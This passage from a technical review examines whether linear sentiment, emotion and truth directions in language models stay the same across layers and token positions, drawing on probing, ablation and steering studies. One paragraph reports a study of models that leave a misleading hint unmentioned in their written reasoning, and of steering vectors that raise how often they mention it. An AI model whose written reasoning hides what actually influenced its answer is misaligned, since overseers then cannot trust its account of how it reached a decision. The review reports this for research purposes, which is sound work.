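The paper's abstract reports the first two accuracy losses as 76% and 36% of above-chance accuracy. Guessing between two labels is right half the time, so only 50 of the 100 percentage points are above chance. Removing the direction everywhere lowers accuracy by 38 of these 50 points, or 76%, and removing it at commas lowers it by 18, or 36%.

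The abstract also describes the loss at commas as nearly half of the total. This is right for accuracy (18/38, or 47%), but commas account for only about a quarter of the loss in logit difference (18/71). Accuracy can exaggerate the effect because a small drop in logit difference is enough to flip the classification of reviews that the model only just got right.

For the third row, the researchers replaced each comma's activation with the average over all commas in the dataset. This removes everything that distinguishes one comma from another, yet it hurt performance about as much as removing only the direction from the template. If commas stored sentiment along a perpendicular direction, the second row would be near zero and the third would be unchanged. So the information the model uses at commas to classify these reviews seems to lie mostly along the template direction.

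This is the paper's strongest result on sharing between positions. A direction fitted at commas could still have a cosine below 1 with the one fitted at adjectives, because the comma activations may also differ between positive and negative reviews along directions that later layers ignore.

### Negated words and the first-layer direction

Tigges and colleagues fitted a separate direction at each layer for their ablations, so those results cannot show whether the direction stays the same from layer to layer. Their negation test is more informative because it used a single direction throughout, the K-means direction from the first layer of GPT2-small. They used it to score the word "doubt" after every layer in "Don't doubt it", a phrase that is not negative even though "doubt" is. The score started out negative and became positive after a few layers.

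They then measured the change in score between layers 1 and 10 for 27 negated words. The score's sign flipped for 100% of the words with logistic regression, 96% with K-means and DAS, 89% with the mean difference and 78% with PCA. They specify a first-layer direction for K-means but don't give the layer for the other four methods, though the natural reading is that they used the first layer for all five.

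If layer 10 kept only unrelated information along the first-layer direction, we would expect about half the signs to flip. The result therefore suggests that at least part of the sentiment signal stays along that direction. A drift in the scores of all negative words could also make some of them change sign, whether or not anything negates them. Tracking the same words in sentences without negation, such as "I doubt it", would be a useful control.

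The flip changes a word's value along the direction, not the direction itself. This is easy to miss when comparing fitted directions. Suppose the mean score is −3 for "doubt" and +3 for "like" after layer 1, and that negation changes these to +2 and −2 by layer 10. A mean-difference direction fitted only to negated phrases would then reverse between the two layers, with a cosine of −1, even though the model would be using the same axis throughout. A direction fitted to ordinary phrases could have a cosine of +1 between the same layers.

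Tigges and colleagues also looked for MLP neurons whose output weights point along the sentiment direction. One neuron in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation, another in layer 5 on negative words after a contraction such as "didn't", and another in layer 6 on "but" after "not bad". Neurons like these could reverse a word's sentiment by adding to the activation along that same direction. The researchers call these examples anecdotal, but the examples fit the negation test results.

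### What the single direction means

The paper compares directions across positions in some tests and across layers in others, so it helps to list where each direction came from and where it was used.

| Test | Direction from | Used at |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying verbs and adverbs | adjectives, each layer | verbs and adverbs, same layer |
| Patching real reviews | template reviews, each layer | review text, same layer |
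| Ablating real reviews | template reviews, apparently each layer | every token or only commas, same layer |
| Negation | adjectives, layer 1 | negated words, layers 1 to 10 |

In the patching test, the directions worked best on real reviews near the middle of the model. Tigges and colleagues speculate that models form abstract concepts there. But the test used a separate direction for each layer, so it does not compare directions between layers.

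The paper and its appendix report cosines between sentiment directions only for the five methods at one site. They give none between directions fitted separately at adjectives, verbs and commas, or between directions from different layers. The claim of a single direction therefore depends on the results of using a direction from one place at another. Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component shared by several more specific ones.

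### The same emotion vector at different tokens

The most detailed later evidence on token positions comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model from Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. This gave one vector per emotion at each layer.

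Their results agree with the idea that sentiment reaches neutral tokens. In two versions of one prompt, a user says that things in a marriage have been "really good" or "really hard", then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In early layers, the model's representations of the two versions differed mainly at "good" and "hard". In late layers, they also differed at the shared words about the party, and especially at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply.

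Negation also took effect in later layers. In early layers, the vector for an emotion was about equally active at the emotion word whether or not the user felt that emotion. By the late layers, its activity in the negated version had fallen to near zero. In GPT2-small, the score changed sign instead, which makes sense because the older sentiment direction runs from negative to positive. A vector for happiness alone need not become strongly negative, because someone who isn't happy isn't necessarily sad.

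Sofroniew and colleagues also found that one vector can give different readings at neighbouring punctuation marks. They used eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of the reply, such as a user who is nervous about AI. Scores at the punctuation ending the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores at the colon after "Assistant". Scores at the colon correlated more strongly with the emotion of the reply (0.87) than scores at the user's punctuation did (0.59). The vector seems to measure the user's emotion at the user's punctuation and the emotion of the upcoming reply at the colon. A low correlation between scores at two positions may therefore mean that the same direction describes different speakers.

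Wording alone can be enough to predict much of the label, as Garg found for some truth datasets. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) trained classifiers on averages of static word vectors, which do not change with context. The classifiers identified 27 emotions in written comments with a mean AUROC of 0.79–0.82. Excluding comments that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the mean AUROC by only about 0.01.

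Differences at identical tokens are harder to explain by word associations, because a token's static vector doesn't change with context. The static vector of "party" is the same after "good" and "hard", and that of a comma is the same after "loves" and "hates".

### Stable relations between emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues report that the structure of the emotion vectors is stable from the early-middle to the late layers. They computed the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors at each of 14 layers and found that the resulting tables, one per layer, were similar.

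This result could hold even if the vectors changed direction between layers. Suppose "happy" and "sad" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at one layer, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) at a later one. Their cosine is −1 at both layers, so the two tables match perfectly, but the cosine between the two "happy" vectors is 0. The result fits both fixed directions and the shared rotation that Oskin found in small models.

### Which layers carry emotion

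Several studies from 2025 trained separate probes at different layers and differ on where emotion is easiest to detect. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) found sentiment easiest to detect in the middle layers of Llama models, and emotions in the early ones. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) probed two small models at five depths and found that emotion probes were most accurate in the middle-to-late layers. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* also found that the last token was not consistently the best position to probe.

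Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, attribute such disagreements to differences in datasets and prompts. They trained probes at the last token to distinguish six emotions. When the prompt gave no instruction, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on Twitter messages peaked at 0.57, which it first reached at layer 3. When the prompt told the model to identify the emotion, accuracy kept rising to 0.81 at layers 25 to 27. The same model can therefore seem to represent emotion in early or late layers, depending on whether it is asked to identify the emotion.

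This matters for comparisons between positions because an instruction changes what the model uses the last token for. Without an instruction, the model may not need to bring the emotion of the message to that token. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) used prompts that do include an instruction, asking a model to express a particular emotion. The last token was identical in every prompt, so its activations started out the same, but they formed separate clusters for the emotions from layer 9 onwards.

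Maheswaran and Desarkar also compared emotion vectors from different datasets. The vectors had high cosine similarity, and those from one dataset could classify examples from another with little loss of accuracy. This fits with how well the adjective direction carried over to real reviews. It is evidence of a common direction across kinds of text at the same token, but the evidence does not extend to different tokens.

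### How much of sentiment one direction captures

Averaging over many examples can make a single direction look more complete than it is. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* with 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation. A language model described each event with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences, which gave 3,536 texts. The researchers subtracted each negative text's activation from that of its positive counterpart, then averaged the differences over 155 of the events to get a shared sentiment direction. They did this separately for every layer of a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model.

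On new events, the average difference had a median cosine of 0.953–0.975 with the shared direction. For individual pairs of texts, the direction captured only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference. Taking the square root gives a cosine of about 0.41–0.55 for a typical pair. Averages agree much better because the parts that vary between texts largely cancel out.

Some of what remains after removing the shared direction is systematic. Du and colleagues could still use it to identify the tone of a pair, with an accuracy 11–36 percentage points above a strict baseline from shuffled labels. On Llama, they also used these leftover components to steer the tone of generated text, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment.

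The results again varied with token position. When they averaged activations over all the tokens of a text, tone became easier to identify in later layers, but at the last token it was already identifiable in the early-to-middle layers. Two sentiment directions can therefore differ because one comes from formal reviews and the other from casual ones, and how much they differ for this reason may depend on the layer and the token. Using the same texts at both sites keeps the mix of tones constant, although the model may still encode tone differently at each site.

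## Truth directions across layers

Inserting "not" into a simple statement reverses its truth value, so negated statements are a good test of what a truth probe has learned. A probe can be almost perfect on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at both an early and a late layer, yet at the early layer rank the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France" above the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Japan".

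### City statements and their negations

The data for this test come from Marks and Tegmark. They took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants from a public list of world cities, leaving out city-states and cities that share a name. For each city they wrote one true statement and one false one, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." They drew the wrong countries at random, in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so a sentence that ends in "China" is about as likely to be true as false.

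Each city appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, and each country appears about equally often in both, so neither word alone reveals the label. A probe has to detect something about the pair, but that could still be the close association between, say, Paris and France rather than the truth of the statement.

A second set of statements adds "not", so the statements with closely associated pairs are the false ones. A probe that detects truth should separate true from false statements in both sets. A probe that detects association should rank the false negated statements above the true ones, giving an AUROC near 0, and a probe that detects nothing relevant in the negated statements should score about 0.5 on them.

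### From opposite directions to a common one

Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the early layers, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two sets. They then separated along roughly perpendicular axes, at around layer 12, and finally along a common one.

Some algebra shows what this sequence requires. Let d₁ be the class difference (true minus false) for the affirmative statements and d₂ the one for the negated statements. Any two such vectors can be split into

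g = (d₁ + d₂)/2 and p = (d₁ − d₂)/2,

so that d₁ = g + p and d₂ = g − p. The part g is the same in both sets, and p changes sign when the statement contains "not". The dot product of the two class differences is then

d₁ · d₂ = |g|² − |p|².

The sign of the cosine therefore depends only on which part is longer. If g is (3, 0) and p is (0, 4), the class differences are (3, 4) and (3, −4), with a cosine of −0.28. If g grows to (4, 0), the class differences are perpendicular. If g then grows to (7, 0) while p shrinks to (0, 1), their cosine is 0.96. The perpendicular stage occurs when the two parts are equally long, so it does not need a separate explanation.

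Marks and Tegmark's own interpretation has the same form. In it, p would be a feature such as close association, and g would be a more abstract feature that becomes more prominent in later layers.

They found a similar contrast between models of different sizes. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in LLaMA-2-70B they separated along a common direction. A feature for "the first number is bigger" would explain the reversal in the smaller model, since it correlates with truth in the first set and with falsehood in the second.

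The evidence for the sequence across layers is visual, so it doesn't give cosine values. It also compares two sets of statements at each layer rather than one set across layers. The angle between the two sets' directions could shrink from 180 degrees to 0 because one direction turned by 180 degrees or because both turned by 90.

### Nine tasks at every layer

Poulis and colleagues made both comparisons with trained probes. They used two Llama and two Gemma models, which have 26 to 42 layers and between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their nine tasks include the two sets of city statements, and their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

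| Task | What the statement is about | Where the probes work |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one city and its country | early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| F1 | the same, with "not" | early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| F2 | two city facts joined by "and" | early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| F3 | how many of two cities are in a country | early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
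| F4 | how many of five cities are in a country | late layers, AUROC about 0.8 |
| F5 | counts for two countries among six cities | late layers, imperfectly |
| A1 | a sum with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | late layers, well |
| A2, A3 | sums with two or three operations | late layers, imperfectly |

Each task had 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. The false sums were off by 1 to 10, so that the errors weren't obvious. Each layer had its own logistic regression probe, trained at the final full stop on 70% of the statements and tested on the rest. The input was the statement alone, with no request to judge it.

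F3 behaves like the simple factual tasks, although it looks like a counting task. Poulis and colleagues think the model takes a shortcut and checks the two cities directly, as it would for F2. When they lengthened the list to three cities, the probes' performance dropped sharply, and adding a fourth and fifth city made little further difference. This suggests that keeping count is the difficult part, but the researchers say they cannot rule out an effect of sentence length, which also increases with longer lists.

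The truth direction for arithmetic appears late, which is less surprising because a model can't represent whether 37 + 15 = 52 is correct before it has computed the sum. Poulis and colleagues cite evidence that models compute sums in their middle and late layers. At layer 12, the A1 probe's AUROC was still only about 0.65.

### Why near-perfect probes reverse

From layer 4 onwards, the F0 probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. The researchers also tested each probe on the negated statements at its own layer. At layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both sets.

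An AUROC near 0 rather than 0.5 means that the early probes still detect something in the negated statements that "not" does not affect, possibly how closely the terms in each statement are associated.

To measure this, Poulis and colleagues used two directions from *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), which proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace of a model's activations. The first direction, t_G, separates true from false statements, whether they are affirmative or negated. The second, t_P, also separates them, but true and false statements swap sides when they are negated. For a single pair of datasets, these directions correspond to g and p above.

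In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the balance between the two changes with depth:

| Layer | Share of truth-related variance along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | larger than t_P's |

These shares give a rough estimate of the angle between the affirmative and negated class differences. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and the shares are proportional to |g|² and |p|², the cosine of that angle is (0.1 − 0.38)/(0.1 + 0.38), or about −0.58, at layer 7, 0 at layer 12, and positive by layer 16. The order is the same in LLaMA-2-13B, so two Llama models from different generations appear to go through the same stages.

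A cosine of −0.58 is enough to reverse a probe's ranking almost completely. Suppose a mean-difference probe separates true from false affirmative statements by six standard deviations, and the noise is the same for negated ones. It then separates true from false negated statements by 0.58 × 6, or about 3.5, standard deviations in the wrong order, which gives an AUROC of about 0.007.

Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition between two stages of processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. The shares support this, since someone who studied only layer 7 would have found mostly t_P, and someone who studied only a later layer would have found mostly t_G.

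Their statement that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity is less exact. Every F0 statement is affirmative, so a probe trained on F0 cannot learn the difference between affirmative and negated sentences. t_P tracks the product of truth and polarity. If we write +1 for true and for affirmative, and −1 for false and for negated, "Paris is in France" gives (+1) × (+1) = +1 and "Paris is not in France" gives (−1) × (−1) = +1, while "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan" both give −1. In the city data, this product is +1 exactly when the city and country are closely associated, so we cannot tell from these statements alone whether the early layers represent the product or the association.

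One remedy is to train on both sets together, so that p cancels and the mean-difference direction is g alone. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the negated city statements to the training data made probes better at judging negated statements about Spanish vocabulary.

### Cosines between layers

Poulis and colleagues also computed the cosine between probes from every pair of layers, separately for each task. For F0 to F3, probes from early layers point in different directions, while those from late layers are more similar to one another, with a sharp change in the middle layers. This convergence is weaker for the harder counting tasks and the arithmetic tasks. The paper presents the cosines as colour maps and does not discuss individual values, so we can't say whether "more similar" means a cosine of 0.5 or 0.9.

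This change isn't visible in the AUROCs on F0, which are nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But it happens at roughly the depth where t_G overtakes t_P and the reversal on negated statements ends, so the early and late probes probably differ at least partly because they detect different properties.

The similarity of the late probes needs more caution, because even probes for random labels might have high cosines late in the model. They would be trained on the same sentences, and the residual stream changes relatively little in late layers. The harder tasks provide a partial control, since their probes come from the same layers but converge less. We would expect them to converge just as strongly if the residual stream carried every direction forward equally well.

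However, the harder tasks also have weaker signals. At layer 25, the F0 truth direction captured 17% of the activation variance, compared with about 1% for F4 and F5 and 0.5% for A3. Weak signals make the fitted weights noisier, and the arithmetic probes had only 700 training statements, against 1,116 for F0. Part of the weaker convergence could be estimation error. Split-half cosines for each task and layer would show how much, but the researchers do not report any. They also compare the weights of trained probes. These weights can differ between layers because the noise changes, even if the class difference stays the same.

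Transfer between tasks gives some independent evidence about what the late probes detect. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on F0, F1 and F2. Sums contain neither cities nor countries, so this probe cannot have learned anything specific to geography. But a probe trained on F3 reached only 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4 itself. The direction that city facts share with simple sums evidently does not extend to longer counts. Poulis and colleagues found this limit in all four models.

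### Henry's survey of other concepts

The colour maps cover a few models and one broad subject. Henry, an independent researcher, has measured many more concepts and reports numerical results, but his survey of 17 concepts doesn't include truth. The closest concept is deception, and human raters marked its example pairs as valid in only about 63% of ratings, because the contrasting texts often expressed the opposite of deception instead of its absence.

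The directions at the start and end of a concept's segment of layers had a mean cosine of 0.285. The cosine was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B. Llama-3.1-8B, the base version of Poulis and colleagues' main model, averaged 0.205.

Henry's split-half cosine of 0.970, which he calls a noise floor, comes from the layers with the best separation, so the direction at the start of a segment may be noisier. Even if the split-half cosine there were 0.5, correcting for noise would raise an observed cosine of 0.285 to only about 0.41, still far below 1.

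In Gemma-2-2b, the split-half cosine was only 0.760 even at those layers. Henry approximates this cosine as 1/(1 + c/n), where n is the number of example pairs and c is about 49 for Gemma-2-2b and 3.3 for GPT-2. With 125 pairs in each half, the formula gives 0.72 for Gemma-2-2b and 0.97 for GPT-2. Poulis and colleagues also used an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b, so the cosines between its layers may have a lower ceiling than those for the Llama models. However, the city statements could give a clearer signal than Henry's paragraph-length texts, so the value may not apply to them.

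Longer segments tend to have lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53), but this matters much less for changes from one layer to the next. In a typical segment, the direction's cosine with the previous layer was about 0.62 at its largest single-layer change. Henry uses absolute cosines, which hide reversals. This would be a serious flaw in a study of truth probes, where reversals are among the main findings.

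In the second version of his preprint, from August 2026, Henry withdraws several claims he had made in May, including that a concept's direction settles at the end of a segment and then stays stable through the remaining layers. He had compared the direction at the end of a segment only with the direction at the next layer. In 493 of the 1,091 cases, the segment ended at the model's last layer, so that layer was compared with itself and the cosine was 1 by construction. Without these cases, the average cosine falls from 0.906 to 0.828. This average measures similarity across a single layer, so it doesn't show whether the direction stays stable through the remaining layers.

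He also withdraws a claim about why late probes work better. He had compared removing each concept's direction just after its segments with removing it at the layers inside them where separation was best, measuring how much separation remained at the model's final layer. Removal after the segments left less separation in 341 of the 493 combinations (69%). He had attributed this to the direction having settled, but those layers are also later, so the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the separation.

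Henry's first control for depth was flawed because it compared removing the direction at one layer with removing it at several. When he matched both the depth and the number of layers, removal after the segments did better in only 263 of the 493 combinations (53%), about what chance would produce. He now attributes the advantage to depth.

This correction leaves the low cosines unchanged, but it removes one reason to think that the end of a segment marks a special stage in a concept's development. Similarly, a middle layer where truth directions stop changing may be a good place for a probe simply because it is late enough, not because the concept has finished developing there.

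### Directions that last over many layers

Low cosines between distant layers are common but not universal. Gilg and colleagues' preference probes had pairwise cosines of at least 0.5 across 30 layers of Gemma-3-27B.

A result for one direction may not hold for others meant to capture the same property. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compares nine ways of constructing a direction for risk-taking, such as from instructions to take risks, the model's own choices in a card game or descriptions of a thrill-seeking person. Within a layer, the directions that changed the model's behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that changed how it described itself. Tracking one of these directions across layers would therefore not show how the model represents risk in general.

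A direction that lasts across many layers could also track a surface cue, since such a cue could keep its direction just as well as an abstract disposition could. In the same study, the vectors from task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour after the researchers removed directions for surface cues, such as words about larger quantities.

By contrast, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports a low cosine between steering vectors with similar effects. The study gave models questions along with a hint at a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and looked for a vector that makes the model mention the hint in its written reasoning. On Gemma-3 12B, adding such a vector raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint from 62% to 89% on one benchmark.

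For each type of hint and each benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues built the vector at the layer where a probe best predicted whether the model would mention the hint. Three of the four vectors for different hints had cosines of 0.49–0.82 with one another, compared with 0 ± 0.02 for random directions. However, the vector from the BBH benchmark came from an early layer and did not align with the vectors from the other two benchmarks, even though it still made the model mention hints on questions from those benchmarks. Both the layer and the questions differed, so either could have lowered the cosine. Still, two vectors evidently don't have to be similar to have a similar effect on what the model writes.

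### An added component or a different property

A probe can change between layers because the model adds new components that carry the same property, or because the probe now detects another property. Neither the cosine between the probes nor transfer on affirmative statements can distinguish these cases. The table below compares two versions of a late layer, with truth as the first coordinate and association as the second. In one version, truth has become stronger and association weaker. In the other, the only change is a further component that tracks association. The early probe is the difference between classes for affirmative statements in the early layer, scaled to length 1.

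| | Early layer | Late layer, different property | Late layer, added component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative class difference | (3, 4, 0) | (7, 1, 0) | (3, 4, 5) |
| Negated class difference | (3, −4, 0) | (7, −1, 0) | (3, −4, −5) |
| Cosine with the early affirmative difference | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Early probe's separation of affirmative statements | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Early probe's separation of negated statements | −1.4 | 3.4 | −1.4 |

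In both cases, the affirmative direction turns by 45 degrees and the early probe still separates the affirmative statements by 5. Only the negated statements distinguish the two cases. At the late layer, the early probe ranks them correctly if truth has replaced association, but still ranks them in reverse if the layer has only added a component.

Poulis and colleagues tested probes on other tasks only at the layer where they had trained them, so they did not run this particular test. Their results still allow us to sort some of the differences between layers:

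- **Layers 4 to 10 compared with the later layers:** The F0 probes reverse on negated statements in the first group and work in the second. At least part of this difference is a change in the property they detect.
- **Layers 4 to 10 compared with one another:** These probes all reverse, so they seem to detect the same property, yet the early directions differ. Added components, rotation or changing noise are better explanations here.
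- **Late layers compared with one another:** The probes work on both affirmative and negated statements, so the remaining differences are more likely to come from additions, such as components for predicting the next word.

The last two groups depend on negation being a sufficient test. Negation rules out association, but Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements cannot separate truth from properties such as being commonly believed. A probe could switch from tracking one of these properties to tracking another without changing its AUROCs on the city data.

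Henry's results can't be sorted this way because he did not test his directions on texts where a concept and its likely substitutes have different labels. He found that later separation depends partly on earlier directions. In three models, he removed a concept's directions only in its earlier segments and measured the separation at the end of the last segment. The separation fell in 37 of 42 cases, with average reductions of 15% to 40% depending on the model. Without the removal, the earlier component may persist to the end, or later layers may use it to compute a new one.

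Truth directions would be easier to compare between layers using g, the average of the affirmative and negated class differences. Association cancels out of g at every layer, so a low cosine between g at layer 12 and g at layer 25 could not come from a change in the mix of association and truth. Poulis and colleagues report how much variance t_G explains at each layer, but not whether it keeps the same direction across layers.

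## Truth directions across token positions

The previous section compared layers at a single token, the last one of a statement. But the truth value of "The city of Paris is in France." is also available at "France", one token earlier, and it has to reach later tokens if someone asks the model whether the statement is true. A truth direction that lasts through many layers at the full stop could still differ from the direction at "France" or at the token where the model gives its answer.

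### Three groups of influential sites

Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop as their main token position after mapping which activations affect a model's answer. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples, one true and one false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The correct continuation is "FALSE", or "TRUE" if "Toronto" replaces "Chicago".

They ran the model on the Toronto prompt and stored its activations. They then ran it on the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one site with the stored one and letting the later layers process the result. For every site, they recorded the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The higher this difference, the more the replaced activation mattered.

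The two prompts are identical up to the city name, so replacements before it have no effect. From there on, three groups of sites stood out:

| Tokens | What the activations probably carry |
|---|---|
| The city name | which city the statement is about |
| The statement's last word and full stop | whether the whole statement is true |
| The prompt's final token | the answer the model is about to give |

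The evidence for these interpretations varies. The interpretation for the city name follows from the experiment's design, because only the city name differs between the prompts. For the prompt's final token, Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output layer directly to the activations, and the highest-ranked words were ones like "true", "True" and "TRUE".

It is a hypothesis that activations at the end of the statement represent whether it is true. These activations can contain information about the whole statement, and they influence the answer. But the activation at "Canada" in the Toronto prompt might encode only that the city is Toronto, and later layers could use this to compute that the statement is true. The probes make this alternative less likely, since directions fitted at the full stop also separate true from false statements on other topics.

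Each stored activation was put back into the token and layer it came from, so the map doesn't compare directions. It would look the same even if the truth directions at "Canada" and at the full stop were perpendicular.

The map also comes from a prompt that asks for a judgement, whereas Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes to statements without one. It also varies by model. In the full results, the 7B and 13B models carried information about the whole statement at the full stop for both city statements and Spanish translations. LLaMA-2-70B did so for city statements but not for translations such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", so whether the full stop is a summary position can depend on the kind of statement even within one model.

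### Why the last word can hide the truth signal

Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word sometimes cluster by word, while those at the full stop separate by truth. One likely reason is that the residual stream at the last word begins with that word's embedding, such as "China" or "Japan", whereas at the full stop it always begins with the same embedding.

This affects their plots because principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variation. Suppose truth moves activations by +1 or −1 along one axis, and the country's name spreads them along another, with a standard deviation of 5 at the last word and 0.5 at the full stop. Truth contributes a variance of 1 at both tokens, while the country contributes 25 at the last word and 0.25 at the full stop. The plot therefore mainly shows countries at the last word and truth at the full stop.

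A probe that reads only the truth axis would work equally well at both tokens in this example. Clusters of statements ending in "China" therefore don't show that truth is missing at the last word or has a different direction there.

However, the extra variation makes the direction at the last word harder to estimate. Suppose the class difference has a squared length of 4 at both tokens, and the total within-class variance is 400 at the last word and 100 at the full stop. With 800 statements per class, the noise ceilings are 0.80 and 0.94. Two identical truth directions, fitted to separate samples of this size, would have an expected cosine of about 0.87. Estimates from the city statements should be somewhat less noisy, because each country appears about equally often in true and false statements and so affects both class means similarly.

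Probes trained at the two tokens could also have different weights because a probe at the last word must cancel more variation between countries.

### Bare statements and evaluation prompts

Poulis and colleagues compared truth directions at two different tokens, although they designed the experiment to test the effect of instructions. Their bare template contains only the statement, so for city statements the probe reads the full stop. Their main evaluation template puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, so the probe reads the end of "Answer:". Three other evaluation templates use different questions but also end in "Answer:".

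They trained a probe for every template, task and layer, and computed the cosines between probes from different templates. Probes trained on bare statements had low cosines with those from all four evaluation templates. Probes from the evaluation templates were closely aligned with one another. The paper shows these results as colour maps and gives no numerical values.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the model seems to encode truth differently when it evaluates a statement than when it merely reads one. But their comparison changes both the instruction and the final token, so either could explain the difference. Similarly, the close agreement between evaluation templates could come from the shared "Answer:" or from the shared task. It probably doesn't come from a direction for one particular answer word, since the answer options are "True" and "False" in one template and "Yes" and "No"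 in another.

They also tested two control templates with the same number of tokens as the main evaluation template:

| Text before the statement | Text after it | Cosine with bare-statement probes |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | (baseline) |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | low |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | not reported |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | not reported |

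With the random words, the probes' AUROCs rose across the layers in much the same way as for bare statements. Neither the longer prompt nor the word "Answer:" is therefore enough to change when truth becomes readable. The neutral instruction did change this pattern. But it did not improve transfer between tasks as the evaluation question did, which let probes trained on arithmetic work almost perfectly on the simple city tasks in the main Llama model. (In the Gemma models, the improvement mostly affected probes trained on harder factual tasks.)

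These results do not explain the low cosines, because probes with similar AUROCs can have different directions. The cosine between probes from the random-word template and probes from bare statements is missing. If it is low, reading at "Answer:" changes the direction even without an instruction to judge the statement, but if it is high, the instruction is probably responsible for the low cosines.

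Recording one more activation per statement would separate the effect of position from the effect of the question more cleanly. In the prompt "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:", one could fit a direction at the full stop as well as at the colon. The difference between these two directions would be due to position, since the same question comes before both. One could then compare the direction at this full stop with the direction at the full stop of the bare statement, where the difference would be due to the question.

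Poulis and colleagues tested transfer between the templates by applying probes trained on bare statements to activations from the main evaluation template at the same layer. For arithmetic, performance dropped sharply at the layers where truth first becomes readable in bare expressions, but the drop was smaller in later layers. For simple city statements and their negations, performance was low at only a few layers and then recovered.

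A probe fitted at the full stop can work at "Answer:" even though a probe trained on that token has very different weights. Either an added component or noise that differs between the tokens would explain this. The low cosines are therefore weak evidence that the model replaces one truth direction with another.

### The case against the last token

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for probing only the final token, that it can attend to all the tokens before it. This makes it possible to read truth there but doesn't guarantee it. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe at the final token had AUROCs of only 0.50–0.58 when Llama-3.1-8B was given random weights, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the signal at that token is learned in training.

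Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that this practice assumes the signal is still present at the end of the statement. They think it is more reasonable to look at the point where the statement becomes true or false. In "Boston is in the US.", this happens at "US", before the full stop.

Orgad and colleagues' results support this objection because their probes detected wrong answers better at the words that give the answer than at the end of the response. But they trained a separate probe for each token, so they did not test transfer between positions. They also studied the correctness of text the model wrote, which may differ from the truth of statements in its input.

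To avoid choosing a token in advance, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad developed sAwMIL, a method based on multiple-instance learning. It treats a statement as a bag of token activations with a single label. To find a direction for true statements, it works in three steps:

1. It fits a linear classifier that looks for a few informative tokens in the true statements and pushes all other tokens to the opposite side.
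2. It selects the highest-scoring tokens from the true statements, but only from the part that settles the truth value, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
3. It trains an ordinary linear classifier with the selected tokens as positive examples and all other tokens as negative ones.

The method finds another direction for false statements and a third for statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," which are neither true nor false to the model because they use invented names. It then combines the three scores.

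The researchers tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They scored each statement once from its last token and once from all its tokens. sAwMIL did about equally well either way. Probes trained only on the last token did substantially worse when they scored all the tokens, even if they had done well on the last one.

Much of this apparent failure to transfer between positions could come from tokens that have no truth value. When a last-token probe scored a whole statement, the highest score at any token decided the result. Suppose a probe gives a confident wrong score to 5% of early tokens. In a sentence with six tokens before the country's name, the chance of at least one such score is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. That score could make the probe fail on the whole sentence even if its direction worked perfectly at both "Latvia" and the full stop. Testing the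 probe on those two tokens alone would show whether its direction transfers between them.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for true and false statements are not exact opposites. The cosines between the two directions were above −1, and were less negative for sAwMIL than for last-token probes. They infer that truth and falsehood do not lie on one axis.

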